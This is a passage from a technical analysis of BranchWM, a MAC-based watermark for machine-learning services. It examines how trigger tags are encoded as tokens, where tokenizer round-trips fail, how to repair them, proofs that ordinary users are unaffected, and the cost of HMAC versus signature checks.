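\mathrm{Verify}_k\big(x_{\mathrm{tri}},\, S_k(x_{\mathrm{tri}})\big) &= 1,\\
\mathrm{Verify}_k\big(x_{\mathrm{tri}},\, S(x_{\mathrm{tri}})\big) &= 0,\\
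\mathrm{Verify}_k\big(x_{\mathrm{tri}},\, S_{k'}(x_{\mathrm{tri}})\big) &= 0.
\end{aligned}$$

The owner's trigger must produce valid evidence from the owner's marked service, but not from an unmarked service or one with someone else's mark.

Zhao and colleagues call this property $(\epsilon, \lambda)$-correctness, which suggests a small permitted error $\epsilon$, but the equations allow none. No scheme can satisfy them as written, because the random key $k'$ could equal $k$, though the chance is negligible. An unmarked language model could also produce the evidence while answering normally. In the simplest version of BranchWM, Verify only compares the answer with a fixed sentence, so if the owner picked a query that asked for that sentence, an unmarked model might well write it.

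DeepTracer sets the same requirements for a trained watermark but states them as probabilities. The marked model must pass with probability 1. An unmarked model, or a marked model tested with the wrong triggers, must pass with probability close to 0. BranchWM's conditions make sense if read the same way, with the first holding with probability at least $1 - \epsilon$ and the other two failing with probability at most $\epsilon$. In the first condition, the size of $\epsilon$ depends on how the owner turns a tag into text.

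### One query through the language-model version

Language models read and write text as tokens, which are whole words or pieces of words. The model's vocabulary $V$ is a fixed, numbered list of tokens. A program called a tokenizer encodes text as a list of token numbers and decodes such a list back into text.

A tag is a string of bits, so it is also a number, and BranchWM writes that number in base $|V|$, where $|V|$ is the size of the vocabulary. Each token serves as one digit. A toy vocabulary of ten tokens shows the method:

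| Number | 0 | 1 | 2 | 3 | 4 | 5 | 6 | 7 | 8 | 9 |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Token | a | cat | no | red | bird | nobody | sings | body | old | tree |

Every token here begins with a space except "body", which can attach to the word before it. Suppose the tag is 364. TriggerGen divides it by 10 and keeps the remainder, 4, then does the same with the quotients 36 and 3, keeping 6 and 3. It stops when the quotient is 0. Tokens 4, 6 and 3 decode to "bird sings red", which TriggerGen appends to the prompt. The detector encodes the words back into tokens and computes $4 + 6 \times 10 + 3 \times 100 = 364$.

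The sample triggers that Zhao and colleagues publish use HMAC-SHA512, a standard MAC built from the hash function SHA-512, and the tokenizer of OPT-1.3B, an open language model. The tag $\sigma$ has 512 bits and the vocabulary has about 50,000 tokens. If $t_0, t_1, \dots$ are the token numbers and $n$ is how many of them the largest tags need, then

$$\sigma = \sum_{i=0}^{n-1} t_i\, |V|^i, \qquad n = \left\lceil \frac{512}{\log_2 50{,}000} \right\rceil = \left\lceil \frac{512}{15.61} \right\rceil = 33.$$

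One of the sample prompts is "Ben's Boy Scout Troop worked for weeks on a float." A query follows these steps:

1. TriggerGen computes the tag of the prompt with the secret key.
2. It divides the tag repeatedly by $|V|$, as in the toy example, and collects about 33 remainders.
3. It decodes the remainders as tokens and appends the resulting text to the prompt. For this prompt, the text begins "BuddyWC cohorts indefinite settle specialschurch visHallBreakuta ost" and continues in the same way.
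4. The owner sends the whole string to the suspect product, which forwards it to the service if it is really using the owner's model.
5. Detect splits the query into a prompt and a possible tag, encodes the last part, and rebuilds the number $\sigma$.
6. Detect computes the tag of the prompt with its own copy of the key and compares the two.
7. If they match, Prove discards the model's answer and returns "I am model B from owner A!"

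Detect splits an ordinary customer's query in the same way. It reads the end as a number and compares it with the tag of the rest. Because the MAC is unforgeable, a match is too unlikely to matter.

This version is for illustration. A raw trigger is several times as long as a short prompt and is clearly not normal writing. The fixed reply is just as easy to spot. Zhao and colleagues therefore also describe a version that hides both the tag and the evidence in readable text.

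They leave the split in step 5 unclear. Their pseudocode divides the query into two pieces of text and encodes the second, but doesn't specify where to cut. In their explanation, the detector instead converts the query to bits and takes a fixed number from the end. That can't work if these are the bits of the text, because tokens vary in length, and 33 of them might fill 100 characters or 300. The natural reading is that the detector encodes the whole query and takes the last 33 tokens.

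### When the tag doesn't survive the journey

Zhao and colleagues argue that the detector always recognises a genuine trigger. Their reason is that a MAC always gives the same tag for the same message and key, and they set aside attackers who tamper with the query. This is true of the tag as a number, but the tag travels as text. The detector recovers it only if

$$\mathrm{encode}\big(\mathrm{decode}(t_0, \dots, t_{n-1})\big) = (t_0, \dots, t_{n-1}),$$

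and tokenizers do not guarantee this. In the toy vocabulary, the tag 472 gives tokens 2, 7 and 4, which decode to "nobody bird". The tokenizer encodes "nobody" as the single token 5, so the detector sees tokens 5 and 4 and computes 45. The owner has made a perfectly valid trigger and the service ignores it.

Several lists of tokens can decode to the same text, but the tokenizer always returns the same list for that text. A tag survives only if its digits happen to form that list. This could fail at many joins in the sample triggers. In "visHallBreakuta", for example, the tokenizer has to find exactly the boundaries that TriggerGen used, with no spaces to mark them.

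Zhao and colleagues do not report how many of their triggers the detector recognised. The closest measurements are in *Addressing Tokenization Inconsistency in Steganography and Watermarking Based on Large Language Models* (Yan and Murawaki, 2025). Yan and Murawaki had three language models write 1,000 texts at each of several lengths, then decoded and re-encoded the tokens. The list of tokens changed in 3.9% of 25-token texts for Llama-2-7b and 8.7% for Qwen2.5-7b, and in 8.1% and 11.1% of 50-token texts. In a separate test, they hid random 128-bit messages, a quarter the length of BranchWM's tag, in generated text. Between 5% and 10% of the messages came out wrong, depending on the model.

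Raw triggers probably fail more often than these figures suggest, because their tokens are effectively random, whereas a language model chooses tokens that fit together. Yan and Murawaki also examined the 64 most likely next tokens at each step and counted those that would break the round trip. For Llama-2-7b, these made up 1.5% of the candidates but only 0.18% of the probability. The troublesome tokens were therefore mostly ones that the model was unlikely to pick, and a random tag picks them as readily as any other. If each of 33 tokens had an independent 1.5% chance of breaking the encoding, the share of failed triggers would be

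$$1 - (1 - 0.015)^{33} \approx 0.39.$$

This is a rough estimate from a different tokenizer, and it may be too low because even the 64th most likely token fits its context better than a random token.

Later tokens are unlikely to repair the damage. *Tokenization Multiplicity Leads to Arbitrary Price Variation in LLM-as-a-service* (2025) proves that, for the three main families of tokenizer, a list that is not the standard encoding of its text stays non-standard however many tokens follow. Yan and Murawaki observed recoveries in practice. For Llama-2-7b, 9% of the tokens that broke the encoding when the model wrote them caused no problem in the finished text, and for Qwen2.5-7b the figure was 88%. The proof and these observations probably differ because real tokenizers sometimes spread one character over several tokens, and the text looks wrong until the last of them arrives. Random tags seldom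 complete such a character, although language models usually do.

Some tokens in the vocabulary fail every time because the tokenizer never produces them from any text. *Anchored Sliding Window* (2026), a paper on hiding messages in text, calls these tokens "unreachable". If 100 of 50,000 tokens were unreachable, about 6% of raw triggers would contain at least one. Yan and Murawaki found that tokens marking the start or end of a text also caused lasting mismatches in Llama-2-7b under its default settings.

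A rarer fault occurs because TriggerGen stops dividing when the quotient reaches zero, which drops any leading zeros from the tag. In the toy vocabulary, the three-digit tag 064 becomes just "bird sings". If the prompt ends in "tree", a detector that takes the last three tokens reads "tree bird sings", which decodes to 649. It then checks this wrong tag against a prompt that is missing "tree". With 33 digits in base 50,000, the leading digit is zero for about one tag in 5,800.

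The prompt must also arrive intact, because changing a single character changes the whole tag. *TokEval* (2026), a set of tests for tokenizers, covers several ways that encoding and decoding can alter text. A tokenizer may standardise different codes for the same character, change the spacing, or replace a symbol it doesn't know. A detector that encodes the whole query, cuts off the tag and decodes the rest could therefore compute the tag of a slightly different prompt. The application provider's software can also alter the prompt, even if the provider isn't trying to cheat. It may turn the straight apostrophe in "Ben's" into a curly one, or insert the user's message into a longer template of instructions. With a template, the text before the tag includes more than the owner's prompt, and the tag may not be at the end of the query.

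None of these faults harms ordinary customers, because a corrupted tag fails the check and the service returns the model's normal answer. They do interfere with the owner's tests. If the owner suspects relabelling, a failed trigger lets the provider escape detection in that test. If the owner suspects substitution, a missing watermark response counts against the provider, so a failed trigger can make an honest provider appear to be cheating.

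### Repairing the encoding

A raw trigger isn't meant to look natural, so the simplest repair is to stop using tokens. The owner can write the tag in hexadecimal, which uses the digits 0 to 9 and the letters a to f, with each character representing four bits. A 512-bit tag then always takes 128 characters, including any leading zeros. The detector reads the last 128 characters of the query without using the tokenizer, so fused words, unreachable tokens and missing digits are no longer problems. Triggers also keep working if the owner later switches to a model with a different vocabulary. The detector can reject nearly every ordinary query without computing a MAC, because the last 128 characters will include a space or some other character that hexadecimal doesn't use.

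An owner who prefers words can write the tag with words from a fixed list of 32,768, separated by spaces. Each word encodes 15 bits, so a tag takes 35 words, two more than the 33 tokens of the original method. The detector splits the text at the spaces and looks up each word in the list.

The owner can also keep the original encoding, with more care. TriggerGen should always produce exactly 33 digits, even if the last ones are zero, and put a line break between the prompt and the tag so that the two cannot fuse. The owner should then run Detect on each trigger before using it and, if it fails, pick another prompt, which gives a new tag. Even if nine in ten triggers failed, the owner would need only ten attempts on average, and each takes negligible computation.

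The owner can't fix a failed raw trigger by replacing the offending token, because the tag determines every token. Schemes that store less in each token make replacement possible. *Look It Up* (2026) describes an output watermark that stores one bit per token, so many tokens can express the same bit. Its generator checks the encoding after every token and draws another if the check fails. On Llama-2-7b, the checks added 139 milliseconds to the time needed to generate 200 tokens. The same method would suit triggers that hide their tags in readable text, because the writer can also choose between words there.

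Protecting the prompt takes separate measures. TriggerGen and Detect can both standardise spaces, apostrophes and character codes before they compute the tag. Templates are harder. If the service receives the user's message separately from the provider's instructions, the detector can check that message alone. Otherwise, the owner could compute the tag over a fixed number of characters, such as the last 100 of the prompt. The detector would then search the query for a run of 128 hexadecimal characters, check the tag against the 100 characters before the run, and ignore the rest of the template.

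These repairs don't weaken the guarantee for ordinary customers. The detector still accepts a query only if it contains a valid tag, and searching a template adds at most a few more places where a valid tag could occur by chance.

### Versions, publication and code

Zhao and colleagues first posted the paper in December 2023 and revised it in April 2024. The protocol works the same way in both versions, but most of the names changed. BranchWM was originally BBWP, TriggerGen was Backdoor-Activate, and Branch was Backdoor-Collection, which explains why one of its definitions describes gathering evidence. The 2023 text specified ECDSA, a digital signature scheme, for the language-model example, although the pseudocode beside it used a MAC. The revision's sample triggers use HMAC-SHA512, but the explanation still refers in places to a signature and a signing key.

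The revision also corrects an error that had put unmarked services permanently in the forensic state. It adds the sample triggers, a speed comparison of cryptographic tools, and a sketch of the method for image classifiers. Its definition of performance-lossless is stricter because it now covers a tester who can ask for triggers. The pseudocode for converting tags to tokens and back is unchanged, so the encoding faults remain.

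In the April 2024 version, Zhao and colleagues noted that they had submitted the paper to *IEEE Transactions on Dependable and Secure Computing* and would soon make their code public. A search in December 2026 found neither a journal version nor the code. Without the code, outsiders cannot tell where the original detector cuts a query, or whether it recognises the sample triggers in the paper.

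## Why ordinary users lose nothing: the proof and its gaps

BranchWM changes an answer only when its detector accepts a query. Ordinary users therefore see unchanged performance if nobody without the key can send a query that the detector accepts, and Zhao and colleagues derive this condition from the security of the MAC. Their conclusion is correct for HMAC, but some of their definitions are faulty, including one that, read literally, excludes every working watermark.

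### The definitions

A pseudorandom function is a keyed function whose outputs look random to anyone without the key. The standard of comparison is a truly random function $R$, which assigns $t$ fresh coin flips to each new input and repeats them if the same input comes back. Let $F_k$ be a keyed function that also returns $t$ bits. A tester $B$ submits inputs of its choice to one of the two functions, sees the outputs, and finishes with a guess of 0 or 1. Its advantage is

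$$\mathrm{Adv}^{\mathrm{prf}}(B) = \Big|\Pr\big[B^{F_k} = 1\big] - \Pr\big[B^{R} = 1\big]\Big|,$$

and $F$ is pseudorandom if this is negligible for every tester with a realistic amount of computing time. Without the limit on time, no such function could exist. A 128-bit key selects one of only $2^{128}$ functions, so an unlimited tester could try every key and see whether one of them explains the outputs.

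A pseudorandom function can serve directly as a MAC. The tag of a message $M$ is $F_k(M)$, and whoever checks the tag recomputes it.

In the forgery game for existential unforgeability (EUF-CMA), an attacker that has collected tags for $M_1, \dots, M_q$ submits one pair $(M^*, \sigma^*)$, and its advantage is

$$\mathrm{Adv}^{\mathrm{forge}}(B) = \Pr\big[\sigma^* = \mathrm{Mac}_k(M^*) \text{ and } M^* \notin \{M_1, \dots, M_q\}\big].$$

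"Existential" means that a forgery on any new message counts, even if the message is gibberish. The lecture slides *Message Authentication* justify this strict rule on the ground that the designers of a general-purpose MAC cannot know which messages will matter, although a bank, for example, would hardly care about forged nonsense. A watermark needs the strict rule regardless, because a nonsense query that triggers the branch is enough to distinguish the marked service from the unmarked one.

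Zhao and colleagues add a property of their own, the "unaccessible trigger", which their first version called "unlearnable". It compares two attackers. The real attacker can query the service and can also ask the owner's trigger generator for triggers. The ideal attacker can only query the service. Each tries to produce a query that the detector accepts, for a prompt it has not given to the generator. If they succeed with probabilities $P_{\text{real}}$ and $P_{\text{ideal}}$, the property requires

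$$\big|P_{\text{real}} - P_{\text{ideal}}\big| \le \mathrm{negl}(\lambda).$$

Finally, a watermark is performance-lossless if every feasible tester $A$ satisfies

$$\Big|\Pr\big[A^{S_k} = 1\big] - \Pr\big[A^{S} = 1\big]\Big| \le \mathrm{negl}(\lambda),$$

where $S_k$ is the service marked with key $k$ and $S$ is the same service without the mark. This is the 2023 version. The 2024 version also gives the tester access to the trigger generator.

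### From a distinguisher to a forger

The proof runs an ordinary tester, who has no triggers, twice, once with $S$ and once with $S_k$. Both runs use the same random choices, including those the language model uses to pick words. The first query is the same in both runs because the tester has not yet seen any answers. If the detector rejects it, both services return the same answer, so the second query is also the same. The runs can diverge only after the tester sends a query with a valid tag.

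Call that event $E$. It can occur in the unmarked run too, where a key exists but no detector uses it. Each probability then splits in two:

$$\begin{aligned}
\Pr[A^{S_k} = 1] &= \Pr[A^{S_k} = 1 \text{ and not } E] + \Pr[A^{S_k} = 1 \text{ and } E],\\
\Pr[A^{S} = 1] &= \Pr[A^{S} = 1 \text{ and not } E] + \Pr[A^{S} = 1 \text{ and } E].
\end{aligned}$$

The two "not $E$" terms are equal, because the runs are identical when $E$ does not occur. Each of the other two terms lies between 0 and $\Pr[E]$, so the difference between the two lines is at most $\Pr[E]$.

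A tester that often causes $E$ can be turned into a forger. In the signature version of Goldwasser and colleagues, the forger checks every query with the public key and submits the first one that passes. A MAC has no public key, so this forger can't recognise a valid tag when it sees one and has to guess. If the tester sends at most $q$ queries, the forger proceeds as follows:

1. It picks a number $i$ between 1 and $q$ at random.
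2. It runs the tester and answers every query with the unmarked model.
3. It splits the $i$-th query into a prompt and a tag and submits that pair as its forgery.

Up to the first valid tag, the tester sees exactly what the marked service would show. So if the tester causes $E$ with probability $\delta$, the forger succeeds with probability at least $\delta / q$. A tester that succeeds 1% of the time within 1,000 queries gives a forger that succeeds at least once in 100,000 attempts on average. This probability is small, but it does not become negligible as the key grows, so it contradicts the security of the MAC.

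### How many false triggers to expect

Dividing by $q$ doesn't matter in an asymptotic statement, where keys can grow indefinitely, but it makes the result useless for a service that answers a trillion queries. A direct comparison with a random function gives a tighter bound.

Let $B$ be a tester for the pseudorandom function. It runs $A$ as before, answers from the unmarked model, and checks every query by sending the prompt to the function it is testing and comparing the output with the tag in the query. It outputs 1 if any tag matches. When the function is $F_k$, a match occurs with probability $\Pr[E]$. When the function is $R$, the answers that $A$ receives have nothing to do with $R$, so neither do its queries. Each query is then just a guess at $t$ coin flips, which is right with probability $2^{-t}$, and the chance that at least one of $q$ guesses is right is at most $q/2^t$. The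 two cases differ by no more than $B$'s advantage, so

$$\Big|\Pr\big[A^{S_k} = 1\big] - \Pr\big[A^{S} = 1\big]\Big| \;\le\; \Pr[E] \;\le\; \mathrm{Adv}^{\mathrm{prf}}(B) + \frac{q}{2^t}.$$

The guessing term $q/2^t$ cannot be improved, because an attacker who sends one prompt with $q$ different tags succeeds against a random function with probability exactly $q/2^t$. A similar theorem in the slides has $2q/2^t$. The extra factor of two comes from bounding the chance that each guess succeeds given that all earlier ones failed, which is slightly more than $2^{-t}$.

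The bound holds whether or not $A$ is hostile, so all of a service's customers together can be treated as one tester that sends whatever they ask. The table gives the number of false triggers to expect from them, assuming that the MAC behaves like a random function and that every query is long enough to contain a possible tag.

| Tag length | Expected false triggers in $10^{12}$ queries | Average wait for one, at a billion queries a day |
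|---|---|---|
| 32 bits | 233 | 4.3 days |
| 64 bits | $5.4 \times 10^{-8}$ | 50 million years |
| 128 bits | $2.9 \times 10^{-27}$ | $9 \times 10^{26}$ years |
| 512 bits | $7.5 \times 10^{-143}$ | $4 \times 10^{142}$ years |

The sample triggers that Zhao and colleagues publish have 512-bit tags, far longer than this purpose requires. An owner can keep only the first 64 or 128 bits of each tag. The shortened function is still pseudorandom, because any test that could distinguish it from a random function would also distinguish the full function when applied to the first bits of its output.

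With 32-bit tags, 233 customers would receive a statement of ownership instead of an answer. That is one query in 4.3 billion, too few for a benchmark to detect. But the service would no longer be performance-lossless in any useful sense, because a tester could find a false trigger by sending a few billion guesses. A longer key wouldn't help, since the guessing term depends only on the tag. The formal claim that the difference is negligible in $\lambda$ therefore also requires the tag length to grow with $\lambda$.

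False triggers would also be spread unevenly across customers, because a fixed key gives each query a fixed outcome. If a million people send exactly the same query, the branch affects either all of them or none, and with 32-bit tags the chance that it affects them all is one in 4.3 billion. A customer who hit a false trigger would see it again on every retry, but changing one word in the query would almost certainly remove it.

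After a review that began in June 2024, NIST, the US standards institute, proposed a minimum tag length of 32 bits and a general recommendation of at least 64 for CMAC, a MAC built from a block cipher. The odds of guessing a tag of a given length are the same for HMAC. Short tags can be safe in a payment system, which can cut off a sender after a few failures. A watermarked service can't cut off users this way, because every ordinary query is a failed attempt. The NIST minimum is therefore too short for BranchWM, but 64 bits protects ordinary users and 128 leaves a wide margin against deliberate guessing.

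### Replaying a trigger

The 2024 definition of "performance-lossless" lets the tester request triggers and use them without limit, so it can send one to the service and read the reply. The marked service returns evidence of ownership and the unmarked one returns a normal answer, so the tester can tell them apart almost every time. This works against any watermark that responds to its own triggers, which means no working watermark can meet the definition. Making each trigger valid for a single use doesn't help, because the tester can be the first to use it.

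Goldwasser and colleagues avoided the problem by defining black-box undetectability and non-replicability separately. Testers receive no triggers in the undetectability definition. Triggers are available only in the non-replicability game, where the attacker has to produce a new one. The 2024 definition can be repaired in a similar way, by barring the tester from sending the service any prompt-tag pair that the generator issued.

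The prohibition has to cover the pair that the detector reads, regardless of the surrounding text. Otherwise, if the owner has made the detector tolerate different apostrophes and spaces, a tester could change an apostrophe in a trigger and send a string that the generator never issued but the detector still accepts.

Zhao and colleagues acknowledge that an attacker can replay triggers but think this has limited practical significance. The effect on ordinary users depends on how much of the query the tag covers. In the original design it covers the whole prompt, so a replay works only if somebody sends exactly the same query, which no customer would do by accident. An owner dealing with providers' templates may instead let the tag cover only the 100 characters before it and have the detector search the whole query. Then anyone who has seen one trigger, such as the application provider, could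 copy those characters and the tag into a web page. A customer who pasted the page into a request for a summary would receive a statement of ownership instead of the summary.

An expiry date limits this risk. A MAC alone does not prevent replay, so *Message Authentication* adds timestamps or counters. A common mistake is to attach the time but compute the tag over the message alone, which lets an attacker attach a new time to an old tag. The owner should therefore compute the tag over both the prompt and the date, and the detector should reject dates that are too old. Counters would be awkward for a service that runs on many servers, because both sides must keep them in sync.

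### A property that a broken detector satisfies

The unaccessible-trigger property has the opposite fault of being too easy to satisfy. A detector that accepts every query satisfies it perfectly, because the real and ideal attackers both succeed with probability 1 and the difference is $1 - 1 = 0$. Yet every customer receives a statement of ownership instead of an answer. A detector that rejects every query also satisfies the property, with $0 - 0 = 0$, but the owner can never prove anything with it.

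The same happens if the owner replaces the MAC with a plain hash, which needs no key. Anyone who knows the design can then compute a valid code for any prompt, so both attackers succeed every time. The property only measures whether seeing old triggers makes it easier to produce new ones, not how easy that was to begin with.

Zhao and colleagues took the comparison from the definition of non-replicability, which needs it because most classifiers have adversarial examples that no backdoor created. BranchWM has no such difficulty. Its detector checks a tag, and a good MAC ensures that nobody can find a valid one without the key. The right requirement is simply

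$$P_{\text{real}} \le \mathrm{negl}(\lambda).$$

Zhao and colleagues describe this stronger requirement when they introduce the property in words, and the weaker version appears only in their formulas. They also rely on the stronger version when they argue that the detector rejects forged triggers. They infer a forged tag directly from an accepted query, without mentioning the ideal attacker.

However, the property does not make the detector accept all genuine triggers, contrary to their claim. A detector that rejects everything also has the property. To recognize genuine triggers, the detector must rely on the MAC and on an encoding that delivers the tag intact.

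### Every query tests a tag

In the forgery game as Zhao and colleagues define it, the attacker submits one pair at the end. But a user of the marked service tests a tag with every query and learns the result from the answer. In *The Power of Verification Queries in Message Authentication and Authenticated Encryption*, Bellare, Goldreich and Mityagin (2004) showed that a scheme that is secure against an attacker with one attempt can be insecure against an attacker with many. Cryptographers had long assumed that the extra attempts made little difference, since a forger could guess in advance which one would succeed, as in the reduction above.

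A contrived scheme shows how this can happen. Each tag is an ordinary tag $\sigma$ followed by a number, which the owner always sets to 0. The checker accepts $(\sigma, 0)$ if $\sigma$ is correct. It also accepts $(\sigma, i)$, for $i$ from 1 to 128, if $\sigma$ is correct and the $i$-th bit of the key is 1. An attacker with a single attempt gains nothing from the extra rule, because a forgery still needs a correct $\sigma$ for a new message. But an attacker who has one genuine trigger can send it 128 times, replacing the 0 with each number from 1 to 128. The service returns evidence when the key bit is 1 and responds normally when it is 0, so the attacker learns the whole key and can then make any trigger.

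The guessing argument fails here because the forger can't predict how the service would respond to an altered version of an old tag. Bellare and colleagues proved that this problem doesn't arise if the scheme is strongly unforgeable, meaning an attacker can't even find a new tag for an old message. MACs based on pseudorandom functions, including HMAC, qualify because each message has exactly one valid tag. An altered tag always fails, so the attacker learns nothing from seeing it fail.

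The problem does not arise for ordinary users because they have no triggers to alter. It would matter if an owner followed Zhao and colleagues' advice that any unforgeable primitive can replace the MAC, and chose one that accepts several tags for the same message.

### Prompts of different lengths

Zhao and colleagues define a pseudorandom function on inputs of exactly $\lambda$ bits, but prompts vary in length, and a function that is secure for inputs of one length can be insecure when lengths vary. The basic CBC MAC is a standard example. It uses a block cipher $E_k$, which scrambles a fixed-size block using a key. The MAC scrambles the first block of the message, XORs ($\oplus$) the result with the second block, scrambles again, and continues through the last block. The final result is the tag.

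If an attacker has the tag $T = E_k(x)$ of a message with the single block $x$, it can form a two-block message from $x$ and $T \oplus x$. Combining any block with itself gives zero, so the tag of the longer message is

$$E_k\big(E_k(x) \oplus T \oplus x\big) = E_k\big(T \oplus T \oplus x\big) = E_k(x) = T.$$

The old tag is also valid for the new message. This attack fails when every message has the same number of blocks, so the CBC MAC can be secure under a definition that fixes message length. In a watermark, the attack would let anyone with one short trigger make a longer one. The proof therefore needs a pseudorandom function that accepts inputs of varying length, which HMAC was designed to be.

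### The corrected theorem

With these changes, the theorem holds. Suppose a tester sends the service $q$ queries and asks the generator $G_k$ for triggers on $g$ prompts. It may not send the service a prompt and tag that the generator has already issued together. If the detector checks at most $m$ possible tags in each query, then

$$\Big|\Pr\big[A^{S_k,\,G_k} = 1\big] - \Pr\big[A^{S,\,G_k} = 1\big]\Big| \;\le\; \mathrm{Adv}^{\mathrm{prf}}(B) + \frac{mq}{2^t},$$

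where $B$ needs about as much time as running $A$ and the model, and calls the function it is testing at most $g + mq$ times.

The proof is the same as the one for ordinary users, except that $B$ must also supply the triggers $A$ requests, computing their tags with the function it is testing. Suppose that function is random. If $A$ has already requested a trigger for a prompt, only one tag is valid for that prompt, and $A$ isn't allowed to send it. If $A$ hasn't, the correct tag is still $t$ random bits that $A$ has no information about. Either way, each tag the detector checks is valid with probability at most $2^{-t}$.

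This proof goes directly from the pseudorandom function to the service. It doesn't use the unaccessible-trigger property or the single-attempt forgery game, so the faults in those definitions don't affect it. An ordinary user has $g = 0$ and no triggers to replay, so the theorem reduces to the simple bound. The factor $m$ is 1 if the detector reads only the end of the query. If it checks ten places in a template, the expected number of false triggers grows tenfold, which is harmless with 64 bits or more.

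### The evidence for HMAC

The proof assumes that the remaining term, $\mathrm{Adv}^{\mathrm{prf}}(B)$, is small. Nobody has proved that any pseudorandom function exists, and such a proof would also show that P ≠ NP, which is still an open question. Cryptographers can, however, prove that HMAC is secure if a simpler component is.

HMAC applies a hash function $H$ twice, with two keys derived from $k$:

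$$\mathrm{HMAC}_k(M) = H\big(k_{\text{out}} \,\|\, H(k_{\text{in}} \,\|\, M)\big),$$

where $\|$ joins two strings. The hash function itself repeats a smaller operation, the compression function, which takes a running value of $c$ bits and the next block of the message and returns a new running value. In SHA-512, the running value has 512 bits and each block has 1,024.

The original security proof for HMAC assumed that the compression function is pseudorandom and that the hash function resists a certain type of collision (two messages with the same output). Researchers then found collisions in the older hash functions MD5 and SHA-1, so the proof no longer applied to them, although nobody had broken HMAC itself. *New Proofs for NMAC and HMAC* (Bellare, 2006) removed the assumption about collisions. Its proof for NMAC, a version with two independent keys, assumes only that the compression function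 is pseudorandom. HMAC derives both keys from one by combining it with fixed constants, so its proof also requires the compression function to stay pseudorandom when two keys related in this way are fed in through the message block.

For an attacker that sees $q$ outputs on messages of at most $n$ blocks, Bellare bounds the advantage against NMAC by

$$\mathrm{Adv}_h(A_1) + \binom{q}{2}\Big[2n\,\mathrm{Adv}_h(A_2) + \frac{1}{2^{c}}\Big],$$

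where $\mathrm{Adv}_h$ is an advantage against the compression function. $A_1$ sees up to $q$ outputs of that function and $A_2$ sees only two. The factor $\binom{q}{2}$, the number of pairs of messages, is about $5 \times 10^{23}$ for a trillion queries. With ten blocks per query, the factor in front of $\mathrm{Adv}_h(A_2)$ is $10^{25}$.

A factor that large would make the bound useless for a small hash function such as MD5, which has a running value of 128 bits. An attacker that tried $2^{64}$ keys would have an advantage of about $5 \times 10^{-20}$, and multiplying this by $10^{25}$ gives a bound above 1. With SHA-512, an attacker that tried $2^{128}$ keys would have an advantage of about $10^{-116}$, and the product is still below $10^{-90}$. These figures hold only if no attack on the compression function beats trying keys. Bellare corrected earlier estimates of this sort after Koblitz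 and Menezes pointed out that some attacks do better by storing large tables in advance. The theorem did not change, and SHA-512 leaves ample room for such corrections.

The best generic attack on HMAC needs about $2^{c/2}$ tags, which is $2^{256}$ for SHA-512. Ordinary users never see a tag, and an owner who investigates suspect products will issue perhaps thousands, so the attack does not threaten a watermark. Bellare also proved that NMAC remains unforgeable under weaker assumptions, even if its outputs do not look random. A watermark needs only unforgeability, so this result gives it some protection if the stronger assumption fails.

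Until recently, HMAC's security proofs covered only keys as long as one block, or 1,024 bits for SHA-512, while most people use much shorter keys, which HMAC pads with zeros. In *When Messages Are Keys*, Backendal, Bellare and colleagues (2023) proved security for all sufficiently long keys, under somewhat stronger assumptions about the compression function. They also warn that a short key and the same key followed by a zero byte produce identical tags. An owner who marks several services should therefore draw every key at random with the same length, or a trigger for one service might work on another.

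In June 2025, NIST asked for comments on a plan to withdraw its 2008 standard, *The Keyed-Hash Message Authentication Code (HMAC)*, and move the content into a new publication. Sönmez Turan and Brandão wrote the draft of that publication, which NIST released in June 2024. The proposed change is administrative and keeps the HMAC specification, so it gives owners no reason to avoid HMAC.

### What "performance" leaves out

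The theorem covers the text a service returns for each query, but not how long the text takes to arrive. Customers who care about speed therefore have to rely on measurements. A tester who measures response times precisely enough might also recognise the watermarked service, even though every answer is the same.

Timing can weaken the tags too. Many programs compare two strings one byte at a time and stop at the first difference, so a guess with a correct first byte takes slightly longer to fail. An attacker who could measure this would try all 256 values for the first byte, keep the slowest, and go on to the next. They would find a 64-byte tag in at most $64 \times 256 = 16{,}384$ queries, instead of up to $256^{64}$ by guessing whole tags. The variation in a language model's response time would make the measurement very hard, but the attack is also easy to prevent, because standard cryptographic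 libraries include a comparison that takes the same time wherever the strings differ.

The theorem also assumes that the code implements the design correctly. When the detector rejects a query, the model must receive exactly the text the customer sent. The service changes for ordinary users if the code standardises apostrophes for the detector and then passes the altered text to the model, if the detector crashes on an unusual character, or if the whole server switches into the forensic state while another customer's query is running. Cryptography cannot prevent such mistakes, but ordinary testing can find many of them. The owner can run the marked and unmarked services on the same queries with the same random seeds and check that the answers match exactly.

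The key needs protection as well. Every server that runs the detector holds a copy, and an employee or intruder who takes one can make as many triggers as they like. Ordinary customers would still be safe from accidental triggers, because their queries are unrelated to the key, but someone with the key could now deliberately plant triggers in text those customers will submit. The owner can then replace the key without retraining the model, which disables every trigger made with the old one.

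## Hash, MAC or signature: cost, trigger length and tests on image classifiers

The guarantee for ordinary users holds with any code that outsiders can't forge. Zhao and colleagues compared an unkeyed hash, a MAC and a digital signature, and chose the MAC largely because signatures take longer to verify. But even a slow signature check takes much less time than the model needs to answer. For text, a better reason to prefer a MAC is usually that its trigger is shorter.

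### The time each check takes

Zhao and colleagues timed SHA-512, HMAC and two signature schemes, ECDSA and FALCON. ECDSA is a common scheme based on elliptic curves, but a large quantum computer could break it. FALCON is newer and designed to resist such an attack. They gave a time in milliseconds only for SHA-512 and listed the others as multiples of it, so the other times in the table are calculated from those multiples. The last two columns compare the time for each check with the times for a small image classifier, which returns a result in 4 ms, and a language model, which starts its output after 470 ms.

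| Scheme | Key (bits) | Output (bits) | Relative time | Time (ms) | Share of 4 ms | Share of 470 ms |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| SHA-512 | none | 512 | 1 | 0.0114 | 0.3% | 0.002% |
| HMAC-SHA512 | 1,024 | 512 | 1.20 | 0.0137 | 0.3% | 0.003% |
| FALCON-512 | 10,248 | 5,520 | 5.26 | 0.0599 | 1.5% | 0.013% |
| ECDSA | 163 | 326 | 64.7 | 0.737 | 18% | 0.16% |

The classifier figure comes from *DEEP-GAP* (Palaniappan, 2026), which measured the speed of two Nvidia graphics processors. ResNet-18 took about 4 ms to classify a single image on the newer L4 and about 6 ms on the older T4, not counting the time to move the image onto the processor. For language models, the research group Epoch AI measured the delay before the first word of an answer. Its fitted curve for Claude Sonnet 5 gives a delay of 0.47 seconds for an empty prompt. The delay typically varied by more than 0.1 seconds between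 requests of the same length, which is over a hundred times as long as the ECDSA check takes.

BranchWM runs the check in parallel with the model, so the check delays an answer only if it takes longer than the model. All four schemes finish well before ResNet-18, so customers wait no longer with a signature than with a MAC if the server has spare processor time.

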